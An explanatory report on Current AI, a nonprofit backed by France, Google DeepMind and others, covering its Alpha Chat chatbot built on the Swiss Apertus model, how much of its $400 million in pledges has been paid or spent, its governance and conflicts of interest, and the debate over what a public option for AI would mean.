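# Current AI and its plan for a public alternative to Big Tech's AI

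## What Current AI is and what was reported in July 2026

Current AI is a nonprofit partnership of governments, foundations and companies. Its stated aim is to provide a "public option" for artificial intelligence (AI) that anyone can use for free, alongside the products of Big Tech, the few large companies that own the leading AI models and the computing behind them. Its backers launched it at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Funders including the French government, Google DeepMind and Salesforce have promised it more than $400 million.

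In July 2026, Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, gave an interview to the technology news site TechCrunch. The Next Web's article *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* quoted from it on 20 July. Bdeir argued that if AI is going to change everyone's life, "there has to be a public alternative", which she compared to the World Wide Web. Language is Current AI's first area of work, and she also criticised how large companies handle the world's smaller languages. In her view, they build multilingual models to win new markets, whether or not the speakers have agreed.

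Under a headline about a nonprofit that "is building" AI's public option, The Next Web reported a large goal and some early results. The goal is a complete set of open AI components, from chips to apps. The results were these:

- In June, Current AI made its first grants, $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon.
- With the Indian government's language unit, it had worked on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection.
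- It had launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations put together in seven weeks.
- It had agreed with the Japanese company Sakana AI to develop shared open components for Japanese and for communities in the Global South.

The Next Web called the spending "modest so far" and left open whether a nonprofit can out-build companies that give models away to gain market share. It did not report a finished public service or a model that Current AI had trained.

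On the evidence so far, Current AI funds other people's work and assembles AI that others have built, though the headline might suggest that it is making its own rival to ChatGPT from the ground up. Alpha Chat runs on Apertus, a language model from two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. There is no sign that Current AI trained or announced a model of its own between July and early December 2026. The Swiss team also made the new version of Apertus that came out on 24 July, four days after The Next Web's article.

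This is consistent with the plan. Alpha Chat is the first milestone of a project called AI Potluck, named after the shared meal to which every guest brings a dish. The project's website, *AI built and owned by the public*, promises a product "assembled entirely out of open source components", which can include somebody else's model. EPFL points out that Current AI and its partners developed and operate the chatbot, and that EPFL manages neither the deployment nor the users' data. How much of the product Current AI and its partners built depends on what the other components are.

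### What goes into one answer

Suppose a gardener in eastern Switzerland asks Alpha Chat, in Romansh, why her tomato plant's leaves are turning yellow. She sees the application, a page with a box to type in. The application sends her question and the earlier conversation to a computer that runs the model. Safety tools, which are separate software, can check the question on the way in and the answer on the way out.

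The model can be thought of as an enormous formula, and the numbers inside it are called weights, or parameters. The Swiss team offers Apertus 1.5 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in two sizes, with about 8 billion and 70 billion weights. To answer the gardener's question, software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The formula takes those tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The computer picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again to get the next, so a 200-word answer takes a few hundred rounds. Running a finished model to answer a request is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

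A model's weights begin as random numbers, and training turns them into useful ones. Computers feed the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and shift the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. They repeat this a great many times. The Swiss institutions trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, and about 40% of the data was not in English, according to the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom (2025). Developers usually add a shorter round of training on example conversations, because a model fresh from the first stage tends to continue a question instead of answering it.

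Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating any of that work. The Swiss team published the weights of Apertus, including snapshots from partway through training, along with the source code and documentation of the data. The licence allows commercial use, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. Current AI and its partners could therefore start from a finished model, which largely explains how they had a working chatbot in seven weeks.

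Another difference is that a developer pays for training before the first user arrives, whereas inference costs money every time somebody asks something. Schneider (2026), in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, calls inference a commodity whose cost rises in proportion to use, and adds that a provider doesn't need a large sum up front, although large providers do have an advantage. Schneider has a stake in this, having founded a cooperative to supply inference, but the basic arithmetic is not in dispute. If a million people use a free chatbot, somebody has to pay for the computing. Computing power was one of the things the ten organisations contributed to Alpha Chat.

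Engineers call the whole arrangement a stack because each layer rests on the ones below it. Chips are at the bottom, followed by the data centres that supply computing, the data, the model, the safety tools and finally the application. There is no official way to divide the stack. The Gap Map, a catalogue of open-source AI that Current AI published at the start of July 2026, uses three layers: infrastructure, model components, and the product that people see. Willison (2026), in *Open Source AI Gap Map*, reports that the first version described 421 products from 228 organisations in detail. These were 266 software tools, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects. Another 24,400 items still needed research, so the proportions may change a good deal.

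Still, hardware makes up less than 5% of what Current AI has catalogued in detail, which fits the findings of Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center. They interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives to concentrated AI, and concluded in October 2026 that working alternatives exist everywhere except in chip manufacturing and in training models on the scale of the most advanced ones. Alpha Chat involves neither. Current AI works where open components are already plentiful, and the chip portion of its "from chips to apps" plan is still an ambition.

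By September 2025, when Current AI was still looking for its first chief executive, public institutions had trained Apertus, a sizeable model with 70 billion parameters, and released it to everyone. This also complicates The Next Web's introductory statement that every big AI model belongs to a private company, although it is debatable whether 70 billion parameters count as big, and the leading companies' models are far more capable.

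### From the Paris launch to the first chatbot

Current AI looked at first like a funding body. On the eve of the launch, Kahn's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) described it as a new foundation for creating "public goods" in AI. Current AI's launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), called it a "partnership" and named Martin Tisné as the founder. Tisné led AI Collaborative, a philanthropic initiative that was one of Current AI's first funders, and was the summit's envoy for "public interest AI", which means AI developed to meet public needs.

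For most of its first year the organisation had no permanent head. In May, Current AI (2025) used the social network Bluesky to announce an interim committee, and in July it advertised for an "initial CEO". Bdeir took the post in January 2026. She had previously run AI strategy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and before that founded littleBits, which made educational electronics. Mozilla later became one of the ten contributors to Alpha Chat.

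| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Current AI launches at the AI Action Summit in Paris, with Tisné as founder |
| 13 May 2025 | It announces an interim committee |
| 2 July 2025 | It announces a closer partnership with Morocco, during a national AI conference in Rabat |
| 16 July 2025 | It advertises for its first chief executive |
| September 2025 | The Swiss institutions release Apertus |
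| January 2026 | Bdeir arrives as chief executive |
| February 2026 | Current AI and its Indian partner present Suno Sutra |
| June 2026 | Current AI makes its first grants |
| About 1 July 2026 | It publishes the Gap Map |
| July 2026 | It launches Alpha Chat in Geneva |
| 20 July 2026 | The Next Web reports on the "public option" and on the agreement with Sakana AI |
| 24 July 2026 | The Swiss team releases Apertus 1.5 |

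The Next Web gave only the month and city of Alpha Chat's launch. The United Nations held its AI for Good Summit in Geneva from 7 to 9 July, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute (2026), so a launch on one of those days is a reasonable guess.

Current AI made its first grants sixteen months after its launch. That is slow for an organisation that began with $400 million in promises, but less surprising given that it had no chief executive for eleven of those months. Almost all the work it can show dates from Bdeir's first seven months, but the device appeared within weeks of her arrival, so some of the work on it had probably begun earlier.

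The July reports also covered the main project, AI Potluck, at an early stage. EPFL describes it as a 12-month sprint towards an easy-to-use product, with Alpha Chat as an experimental prototype along the way. If the sprint began with the seven weeks of work on the chatbot, it should run until about May 2027.

### Fund, build, bridge

At the launch, Current AI's backers set out data, openness and accountability as its three priorities. For data, the MacArthur Foundation, one of the funders, promised wider access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in areas such as media and healthcare. Data came first because Tisné, as Kahn reported, did not see computing power as the bottleneck, which would mean a funder can do more good by opening up data than by buying chips. Openness meant investing in open-source tools and infrastructure, which others can inspect and reuse. Accountability concerned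 how AI systems affect people, and whether anyone outside the company that runs a system can check those effects.

Current AI's present strategy is called "fund, build, bridge". Granted AI, a grant-listing service, describes "fund" as grants to builders who are embedded in the communities they serve. The four grants made in June fall under this part and paid for work such as datasets for more than 50 African languages and tools for auditing AI systems. Granted AI notes that Current AI has mostly awarded its money through partnerships and direct contact, without open competitions, and advises applicants to get in touch.

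"Build" covers the stack, from hardware to applications, in open components that outsiders can audit. Alpha Chat and Suno Sutra are the results so far.

"Bridge" is the vaguest of the three. Granted AI describes it as shared resources and "collaboration infrastructure" for public interest AI around the world, which seems to mean helping scattered projects find and use one another's work. The Gap Map is a good example of how this could work. Current AI released the 1,184 data files behind it under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, and Willison found the data more exciting than the map. A developer who needs an open speech dataset could search the files before spending months making a new one.

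The old priorities (data, openness and accountability) overlap with the new strategy (fund, build and bridge) more than their names suggest, because the priorities are subjects and the strategy is a set of activities. A grant for an audit tool, for example, can serve accountability and count as "fund". All three original subjects still appear in the work. Accountability has perhaps lost the most prominence, since it no longer has its own heading and remains as a requirement on components and a topic for grants.

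The larger change is in the role Current AI claims for itself. Its launch announcement mentioned "developing and supporting" initiatives, so it had never ruled out building. But as late as July 2025, when it advertised for a chief executive, it said its purpose was to "fund open infrastructure, trusted data, & people-first tools". A year later it was calling itself "a global partnership building a public option for AI". The new role brings costs that a grant-maker can avoid. Tisné's remark about computing power suited an organisation that paid for datasets, because a dataset costs little more when a thousand people use it than when ten do, whereas a chatbot's operator needs computing power for every question.

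## The $400 million: pledged, committed and spent

The $400 million in headlines about Current AI is the total that funders have promised. Current AI's plans depend on how much it can spend, which that figure doesn't show. Reports also use several words for the total that mean quite different things.

A pledge is a public promise to give. A commitment, strictly speaking, is a pledge backed by a signed agreement or an approved budget, but people who write about Current AI use the word for any money a funder has promised, paid or unpaid. A disbursement is money that has been paid out, in this case to Current AI's grantees or to build its products. "Mobilised" is the loosest term. Development banks use it for money that other people spend because the bank got involved, which may never pass through the bank's accounts.

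Suppose a foundation agrees to give Current AI $10 million in five equal yearly instalments. A year and a half later, the foundation has paid two instalments, or $4 million, and Current AI has passed on $1 million of that in grants. A company has also donated computing time worth $3 million to one of the grantees. Current AI could then truthfully report $10 million committed, $4 million received, $1 million disbursed or $13 million mobilised.

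### What funders have promised

The $400 million is a commitment in a loose sense. Lomas called it "pledges" in *Google-backed public interest AI partnership launches with $400M+ for open ecosystem building*. Current AI called it an "investment" in its launch announcement, and Kahn called it an "initial endowment".

If "endowment" were accurate, Current AI would receive the $400 million at the start, invest it and spend the returns. At a typical payout of 5% a year, it would have $20 million a year to spend, more or less indefinitely. If it instead spent the whole sum over five years, it would have $80 million a year until the money ran out. The second reading seems likelier, because The Next Web was still describing the money as "commitments" in July 2026, and Current AI can't invest money it hasn't received.

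The total has barely changed since the launch. In July 2025, Current AI reported backing of "over $400 million" when it advertised for a chief executive. A year later, The Next Web also put the figure just above $400 million. Round numbers can omit some new money, perhaps tens of millions, but not a sum on the scale of Current AI's target.

That target is $2.5 billion over five years, to February 2030. Current AI said in the newswire version of its launch announcement that it aimed to raise this amount in total, and the MacArthur Foundation, a founding partner, said the same. Lomas reported a plan to raise $2.5 billion "more", which would make $2.9 billion altogether, but Current AI's and the foundation's own statements are more reliable.

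At a steady pace towards $2.5 billion, Current AI would have reached about $700 million by July 2026. It still needed $2.1 billion in the remaining three and a half years or so. That meant raising about $600 million each year, one and a half times the launch total.

The goal may also have become easier to meet. In 2025 the partners wanted to "raise" $2.5 billion, whereas The Next Web reported an aim to "mobilise" it. The difference may only be the journalist's choice of verb. But if Current AI intended the change, it could count contributions such as the computing power that other organisations gave to Alpha Chat. It could also count money that another group includes in its own total. Current AI said at the launch that it would work closely with donor groups such as the AI for Development Funders Collaborative, and two groups that support the same project could both claim to have mobilised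 its funding.

### Who the funders are

Current AI sorted its backers into four groups at the launch, and only the first consists clearly of major funders.

| Group | Members | What is known about their money |
|---|---|---|
| Core partners | French government, AI Collaborative, Ford Foundation, MacArthur Foundation, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Google, Salesforce | France promised €100 million; Current AI's announcement did not divide up the rest |
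| Country partners | Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia, Switzerland | They promised support; the announcement gave no amounts |
| Supporters | Hugging Face, Instacart, Norrsken Foundation, Pleias, Sakana AI | Kahn inferred that they had committed less than the core partners |
| Champions | Eleven technology founders and executives, including Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral | They signed an open letter of support |

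Some sources give France's share as €100 million and others as $100 million. Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) converted the $400 million to €387 million, and at that rate €100 million was worth about $103 million. The euro figure is probably the original, since the French state budgets in euros. Either way, France promised about a quarter of the total.

The other $300 million or so is harder to break down by donor. Four of the core partners are philanthropies. One of them, AI Collaborative, belongs to the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The MacArthur Foundation's launch statement gave the overall total and the target, but not its own contribution. Neither Current AI's launch announcement nor The Next Web's article gave the sums from Google and Salesforce, which matter most for judging Current AI's independence.

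The "DeepMind" named in the 2026 coverage is probably the "Google" named in the 2025 announcement, since Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. The name may have changed because a different part of the company now manages the same contribution. Counting them as two funders would be a mistake.

Sources also differ on the number of governments. Current AI's launch announcement mentioned eight in the text but listed nine at the end. Kahn's article explains that there were eight besides France. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* gave the number as nine but named ten, adding India. India co-chaired the summit, and its government later worked with Current AI on the Suno Sutra device, but India was not on Current AI's list of country partners.

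A government on that list is not necessarily a funder. The eight had committed to "supporting the partnership and promoting AI in the public interest", which a government can do without paying anything. Current AI mentioned "other leading governments" among the sources of the $400 million without saying which, so some of the eight may well have promised money.

### What Current AI has spent

The clearest figure for spending is the $3.2 million in first grants. That is 0.8% of the $400 million and averages $800,000 for each of the four organisations.

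The 0.8% figure is correct, but it covers only grants and is easy to mistake for total spending. Current AI also pays employees. A staff of twenty at $150,000 each (an invented example) would cost $3 million a year, nearly as much as all four grants. The work on Alpha Chat and Suno Sutra adds to spending too, though The Next Web reported no costs for it. Total spending must therefore be higher than 0.8% of the commitments, possibly several times higher.

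Contributions in kind also make the spending figures harder to interpret. Swiss public institutions, for example, had already paid to train the model behind Alpha Chat, so Current AI's accounts might show a small sum for a product that cost others a great deal. Low spending could therefore be a sign of thrift as well as slowness.

Current AI could not have spent all $400 million by June 2026 if its funders had agreed to pay over several years. With equal payments over five years, about $107 million would have been due in the first sixteen months, and the $3.2 million in grants would be 3% of that. The funders' actual timetable could be quite different. Some of the $3.2 million may also have been awarded but not yet paid when The Next Web wrote about it, since grant-makers often hold back later instalments until the grantee has reported on its progress.

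Even after these corrections, the first grants don't amount to a large programme. Asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir replied, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm." She has a point about the grantees, since $800,000 can pay for years of work at a small organisation that collects recordings of a language. Her answer is less convincing as a defence of Current AI itself, which has advertised its scale from the first day and is seeking another $2 billion.

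### Where the payments would show up

Tax returns are the best place to check what the American philanthropies have paid. The MacArthur, Ford and McGovern foundations are private foundations under US law and must file a public return, Form 990-PF, every year. The return lists the recipients and amounts of grants, and separates those paid that year from those approved for future payment. An entry for Current AI, or for an organisation that holds money on its behalf, would show how much of a pledge the foundation had paid. The returns come out late, and a foundation whose financial year ended in December 2025 could file as late as mid-November 2026. Companies have no equivalent duty to itemise gifts they make directly from their own budgets, so Google's and Salesforce's payments would be easier to find in Current AI's accounts than in their own.

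French budget documents make a similar distinction. Parliament votes one amount that the government may commit in a given year and another, called payment credits, that it may pay out. For a five-year promise of €100 million, the whole sum could appear as a commitment in one year while the payment credits were spread over several. A budget line naming Current AI would therefore not prove that the government had paid, even if it included payment credits, because those only permit payment.

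It is normal for France to commit public money years before paying it out. Ahead of the 2026 budget, the French Senate examined France 2030, a national investment plan, and found that by mid-2025 the state had awarded 74% of the plan's aid but paid out only 26%. New money in the 2026 budget bill would pay for only three quarters of what was due that year, and the agencies that run the plan would have to cover the rest from cash they already held. Nothing connects these figures to Current AI's €100 million, which may have arrived in full. If some of it is unpaid, that alone would not show that France has broken its word.

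Current AI has evidently received some money, since it has hired a chief executive and made grants. Its accounts would show how much, but what it has to publish depends on its legal form.

### Who governs Current AI

Writers have called Current AI a partnership, a foundation and a nonprofit. "Partnership" describes the people who joined, and "nonprofit" means that no owner can take profits. "Foundation" can be a legal category, whose rules vary by country, but journalists also use it for any organisation that gives money away. An American public charity would file an annual return listing its income, spending, directors and highest salaries. If a project is part of another charity, its finances might be reported only within that charity's figures.

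In its launch announcement, Current AI named partners, supporters and champions, but no board members or country of registration. The label "core partner" doesn't show whether an organization has a vote on the budget or only a logo on the website.

Any funders that held seats on the interim committee of May 2025 would have had a lasting influence, since a committee that serves before there is a chief executive would normally set the first priorities and help choose the chief executive. That influence would be less of a concern if a permanent board with an independent majority has since taken over and can replace the chief executive.

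The board matters more because Current AI has mostly chosen its grantees without open competitions. That can make sense for reaching small community groups that don't have staff to write applications. But outsiders can't see who else might have received the money, so they have to rely on the people who approve the grants.

### Google and Salesforce as funders

Both companies sell AI, and Google is one of the handful of companies to which Current AI wants to offer an alternative. A suspicious explanation for their funding is that a funder can keep an alternative harmless without giving any orders. An organisation that needs to find $600 million a year may drop a project that would annoy a large donor, and the donor may never learn that the project existed.

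Google could also benefit from the grantees' work. If a grantee publishes an open dataset of speech in an African language, anyone can train models on it, but Google has more computing power to do so than almost anyone else. The gift is also good publicity for a company that has spent years defending itself against antitrust cases.

The companies also have ties to Current AI's partners. Google and Salesforce have invested in Sakana AI, Current AI's Japanese partner. Sakana AI was already one of Current AI's supporters at the launch, and its chief operating officer, Ren Ito, was one of the champions. Another partner, Masakhane, is a network of researchers who work on African languages. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds Masakhane's African language hub.

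People in the same circle also have personal connections. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists Martin Tisné, Current AI's founder, as a director of that separate nonprofit, which brings together companies and civil society groups. Its other directors include Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation and Helen King of Google DeepMind. Fidji Simo, another of Current AI's champions, was on OpenAI's board when Current AI launched. People who work on AI policy tend to know each other, and these connections don't amount to control, but they do mean that the funders, the partners and the organisation are not dealing with each other at arm's length.

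Bdeir replies, "They're not investors, they're funders." An investor owns part of a company, usually gets a vote and expects a profit. A funder of a nonprofit gets no shares or dividends, so Google can't demand that Current AI earn money for it. She is right about that, which rules out one common way technology projects drift from their original purpose. But the worry about Google was never mainly about dividends, and donors can influence a nonprofit by attaching conditions to a gift or declining to renew it. Google and Salesforce are, however, investors in Sakana AI. If Current AI paid Sakana AI for work, or made its technology more valuable, two of Current AI's funders would own shares in a company that had gained from it. The sums might be trivial for companies of that size, but a board would want to know about them before voting.

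Mozilla, Bdeir's former employer, is a precedent. For years it has received most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox, while keeping Firefox going as a rival to Google's Chrome. Admirers see this as proof that a nonprofit can take a competitor's money and still compete, but critics can point out that Firefox lost most of its users over the same period and that Google had an interest in being able to show regulators it had a competitor.

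Current AI has shown a few signs of independence from Google. Bdeir's criticism of large companies' multilingual models, made in an interview, applies to Google. Alpha Chat runs on a Swiss model, although Google would presumably have liked it to use Gemma, Google's own family of downloadable models. Neither did Google much harm, because a prototype chatbot doesn't threaten its business and a company can tolerate a few sharp remarks.

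France, like Google, is a funder with interests of its own. At the launch, President Emmanuel Macron said that Current AI would help in "developing our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". Several of the champions run French AI companies. France is also the only funder whose share is known to be large, so any preference for French suppliers deserves as much scrutiny as any preference for Google.

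Publishing each funder's share would be the simplest way to narrow the disagreement. Current AI could carry on without Google's money if it were $5 million of the $400 million, but at $100 million Google would matter as much as France as a funder. The next step would be to publish the conditions on the money. Partnership on AI, according to its *Transparency and Governance*, always treats its main corporate funding as general support, which companies cannot earmark for particular projects, and divides its board equally between companies and nonprofits.

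Conflict-of-interest rules for individual decisions help too. The founder of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, later took a senior job at DeepMind while chairing GovAI's advisory board. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* requires anyone with a moderate or strong conflict to stay out of the decision, and GovAI also asks anyone with a strong conflict not to offer an opinion. A similar rule at Current AI would keep a Google or Salesforce representative out of a vote on Sakana AI.

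Written rules are limited because they don't reveal projects that people were afraid to propose. The record of grants is more informative. Current AI already funds tools for auditing AI systems, and Google's Gemini models are an obvious thing to audit. If a grantee used those tools to expose a serious fault in Gemini and then had its grant renewed, the suspicion that Google's money buys silence would be much harder to maintain. If grantees spent years auditing everyone except the funders, it would be hard to attribute that to chance.

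## What a public option for AI would be

The term "public option" comes from the American debate over health insurance. While Congress was drafting the Affordable Care Act of 2010, some scholars and politicians wanted the government to offer its own insurance plan alongside private ones. Congress dropped the idea, but two law professors, Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott, turned the phrase into a general concept in their book *The Public Option* (2019). By their definition, which the Roosevelt Institute quotes in a 2026 report, a public option is a government programme that provides an important service at a reasonable cost and coexists with private suppliers of that service. An article about the book from Vanderbilt University (2019), where Sitaraman teaches, adds that the service must be available to everyone.

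### Libraries and letters

A public library fits the definition well. Anyone in town can borrow a novel for free, and the bookshop across the street stays open. Taxes pay for the library, and voters who dislike how the council runs it can elect a different council.

The US post office is, strictly speaking, a public option only for parcels, where it competes with FedEx and UPS. It has a legal monopoly on letters. A stamp costs the same whether the letter is going down the street in Manhattan or to rural Montana, and *Challenges in Designing Equitable Public Options* (Sitaraman and Alstott, 2021) explains that the busy routes pay for the quiet ones. The monopoly exists because private companies would otherwise take the busy routes and leave the expensive ones behind.

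An AI company can spread the cost of good English over hundreds of millions of users, while good speech recognition for a language with 20,000 speakers costs a great deal per speaker. A public provider that served only small languages would have no income from widely spoken ones to help cover its costs, and would need outside money for as long as it ran.

Sitaraman and Alstott also distinguish between a competitive public option, which offers much the same service as private companies, and a baseline one, which gives everyone a basic level of service that they can top up privately. Social Security, the US pension system, is a baseline option. Bdeir's phrase "public alternative" suggests a competitor to ChatGPT, but a modest chatbot that works in neglected languages would make more sense as a baseline. But what counts as an adequate baseline can change quickly. Sitaraman and Alstott give the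 example of dial-up internet, which might have been enough in the late 1990s but was useless for most purposes by the early 2020s.

### Other ways to make AI serve the public

Regulation changes what companies may do, but doesn't itself supply anything. In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced a bill that would require every AI company to hold a public charter to operate in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* (2026). A charter might make companies behave better, but it wouldn't provide a service to people whose language no company handles well.

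Public ownership of AI companies also differs from a public option. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in shares to a public fund, as Fortune (2026) reported. Americans would then own half of OpenAI, but ChatGPT could stay exactly the same. Nathan Sanders, a writer on AI and democracy, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argue for a public option instead in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They mainly worry that a government would be lenient with the companies to protect its shares. They point to Norway, whose national wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies but, in their view, hasn't made those companies any greener.

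An open-source release gives people a model but not a service that runs it for them. In *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), Katherine Elkins and her co-authors observe that even downloadable models often remain "inert" for most users, who have neither the computers to run them nor the money to pay someone else to.

Current AI's work is closest to charity. A charity can offer the same services as a public library, to the same people and at the same price. But donors can stop giving, and the people who relied on those services can't vote to bring them back.

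### Who has to be in control

"Public AI" is a looser term than "public option". Advocates of public AI mostly agree that the results should be widely available and serve public needs, but they disagree about who must be in charge.

Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI* gives the broadest account. It calls for an ecosystem of projects that promote "public goods, public orientation, and public use" at every step of AI development. In other words, the projects should produce things others can share, aim to meet public needs and make AI accessible to the public. This doesn't specify who owns the projects, so a ministry, a nonprofit or even a company could qualify.

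The Public AI Network (2024), a group of researchers and practitioners, sets stricter conditions in its white paper. Access must be free or at cost, the public must have "ultimate control", and funding must be stable enough to keep the results public permanently. The group is wary of terms such as "open source AI" and "responsible AI", which it thinks companies have begun to co-opt.

*European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026), a proposal for the EU published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, also calls for universal access, public goals and public control. But it says control can be public oversight, public funding or direct public operation. Read literally, this definition could be met by government funding alone, which is a much lower bar than control by voters. The proposal also quotes the Paris Charter on AI in the Public Interest, signed at the summit where Current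 AI was launched. One of the charter's conditions is "ensuring democratic participation".

Sanders and Schneier give the strictest definition. They want governments to establish models that public institutions develop and run "under democratic control", which would give private companies a "competitive baseline" to match or beat. This excludes even well-intentioned nonprofits. *Policy 101*, a Harvard primer Schneier wrote with Hubbard and Nazir, includes nonprofits as long as there is oversight for public benefit.

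Even Apertus, Sanders and Schneier's favourite example, doesn't fully pass their test. In an earlier article in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) call it the world's most advanced public AI model. Swiss public institutions fund and lead it, but its scientists deliberately keep it apart from politics because they don't want to hand over decisions about the project. The team did write a charter of Swiss values for the model and ask about 140 residents what they thought of it. Average agreement was 97%, but the residents were reacting to principles the team had already drafted.

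There is a decent case for that distance. The Roosevelt Institute, which supports public options, warns that a corrupt government can use them to enrich itself between elections. Few people would want a minister to choose a chatbot's answers. Democratic control doesn't have to go that far. A reasonable minimum is that the people who depend on a service can replace those who run it, directly or through representatives.

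### The argument for a public alternative

Bdeir's argument for a public alternative needs two premises besides her claim that AI will change everyone's life. Her criticism of the large companies implies one of them, and the other goes unspoken. In full, the argument might run:

1. AI will affect every part of life.
2. Privately owned AI serves profitable users first.
3. Regulation and competition will not correct this.
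4. Therefore, there has to be a public alternative.

The problem with the first premise is that a technology can reach everyone without everyone needing it. When the journalist Robert Kuttner asked Sitaraman and Alstott about a public version of Facebook, they doubted that Facebook was important enough, morally or democratically, to justify one. Much of what people do with chatbots is no more essential than Facebook. Tarkowski and Sieker, who favour public AI, also treat AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will be gradual.

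In Bdeir's defence, a technology can become essential because other services move onto it. Sitaraman and Alstott do support a public option for broadband, which many people now need for work and school. If a clinic or tax office starts answering questions mainly through AI, a person whose language the AI handles badly loses some access to an essential service. This is a good argument for public AI in those uses, but a weaker one for a public version of everything AI can do.

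The second premise seems to conflict with what companies are doing. They give hundreds of millions of people free access to chatbots, and Bdeir complains that they are expanding into small languages to find new customers. If she is right, companies seeking profit are already bringing AI to some of the people she wants to help.

Her supporters have two replies. Mozilla argues that a market left to itself will concentrate on a narrow set of profitable applications and leave work such as detecting illegal mining underfunded. The Public AI Network adds that cheap services early on are weak evidence, since digital platforms have often attracted customers, locked them in and then raised prices. Companies can also withdraw access. At a Paris technology conference in June 2026, Fortune (2026) found Europe "still reeling" from being cut off from Anthropic's Mythos model. European customers can afford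 to pay, so that episode has more to do with control than with profit. The premise is more convincing as a claim that companies set the terms of access, and can change them, than as a claim that they ignore poor users.

Governments have long used regulation to make private companies serve unprofitable customers. Electricity companies, for instance, must connect remote houses. Sitaraman and Alstott told Kuttner that a regulated single supplier is often better than a public option for services that depend on a costly network. Competition has also achieved some of what a public option would, since rival companies now give away capable models.

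The Public AI Network replies that technology companies often leave a market when they dislike its rules, and cites Meta's decision not to release one of its Llama models in the EU in 2024. An electricity company can't easily leave, because its wires are in the ground and it would lose a captive market, but an AI company that earns almost nothing from speakers of a small language has little to lose by dropping them. This shows only that regulation isn't enough by itself, which is all most advocates claim. Tarkowski and Sieker write that "regulation alone" won't solve the problem, and Sanders and Schneier want public AI to complement rules for companies. Bdeir's argument still works if regulation is useful but insufficient, though it then supports a public service alongside regulation rather than in place of it.

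Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion because of the cost. The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025), an interview with a supporter of the idea, compares public AI to building a second railway network beside the existing one, when a government could instead subsidise branch lines to remote places. The equivalent in AI would be paying a company to serve a neglected language.

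Choosing the size of the subsidy is another difficulty. In a review of Sitaraman and Alstott's book for the legal journal Jotwell, Rosalind Dixon and Richard Holden (2019) argue that too small a subsidy leaves many people without the service, while too large a subsidy drives out private rivals and leaves taxpayers paying for even rich people's use. They note that the US post office lost $3.9 billion in 2018 despite its monopoly on letters. For public AI, too small a subsidy is the more likely problem for now, since Current AI is unlikely to drive out rivals such as Google.

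Supporters can answer that subsidies to companies go wrong too. Sitaraman and Alstott's *Introduction* (2021) to a book of case studies gives the example of American for-profit colleges, which depend largely on federal student aid and often teach badly. Supporters can also argue that a public alternative costs less to build when much of it is free to copy. By Sanders and Schneier's figures, the computing for Apertus would cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial prices, and nobody has to pay that again to use the model.

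A public service can also help people who never use it, because it gives them something to compare private companies with. Economists call this yardstick competition. Dixon and Holden trace the idea to a 1932 speech in which Franklin Roosevelt argued for public electricity because a public supplier's low prices would show customers when a private one was overcharging. The comparison only works if the public service is good enough. If everyone who can afford something better leaves, the users who remain may have too little political influence to get it improved. Sitaraman and Alstott observe that this has happened to public transport in some American cities.

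According to a critical review of their book by the policy site Economics21, they think a public option is likely to do better than other policies when access to the service is fundamental to people's equality or liberty, the market is working badly, and the officials responsible are easy to hold to account for price, quality and access. Bdeir's argument addresses the first two conditions but not the third, so even if every premise is true, it doesn't show that Current AI is the right organisation to run the alternative.

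### Is it like the World Wide Web?

Bdeir wants AI to be "like the World Wide Web, available to anyone, for free". The Web is essentially a set of standards, or rules for writing pages and requesting them from other computers. CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the Web, gave up its rights to the original software in 1993. Copying a standard costs almost nothing, and a billion people can follow the same one without interfering with each other.

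Open AI components resemble the Web in this respect, because a model's weights are a file, and one university's copy doesn't use up anybody else's. But generating an answer takes far more computing than sending a stored web page. The Web was never entirely free either, because users paid for their connections and millions of site owners paid for their own servers to reach readers. The operator of a single public chatbot has to pay for all of its computing. The comparison would fit better if libraries, universities and ministries each ran their own copies of open models for their own users, which a shared open stack could make easier.

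The Web's later history is less encouraging, because a few companies came to dominate search and social media even though the Web's standards stayed open. The Public AI Network cites those markets as a warning. Free components might prevent a monopoly on models but still leave most people using one or two companies' products.

The public doesn't vote on the Web's standards either. A consortium of companies, universities and other organisations agrees on the main ones, and few users have heard of it. That is tolerable because nobody can take an open standard away from people who already use it. But a chatbot's operator can switch it off, change its behaviour or start charging, so it matters much more who appoints the operator.

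### Four services and who controls them

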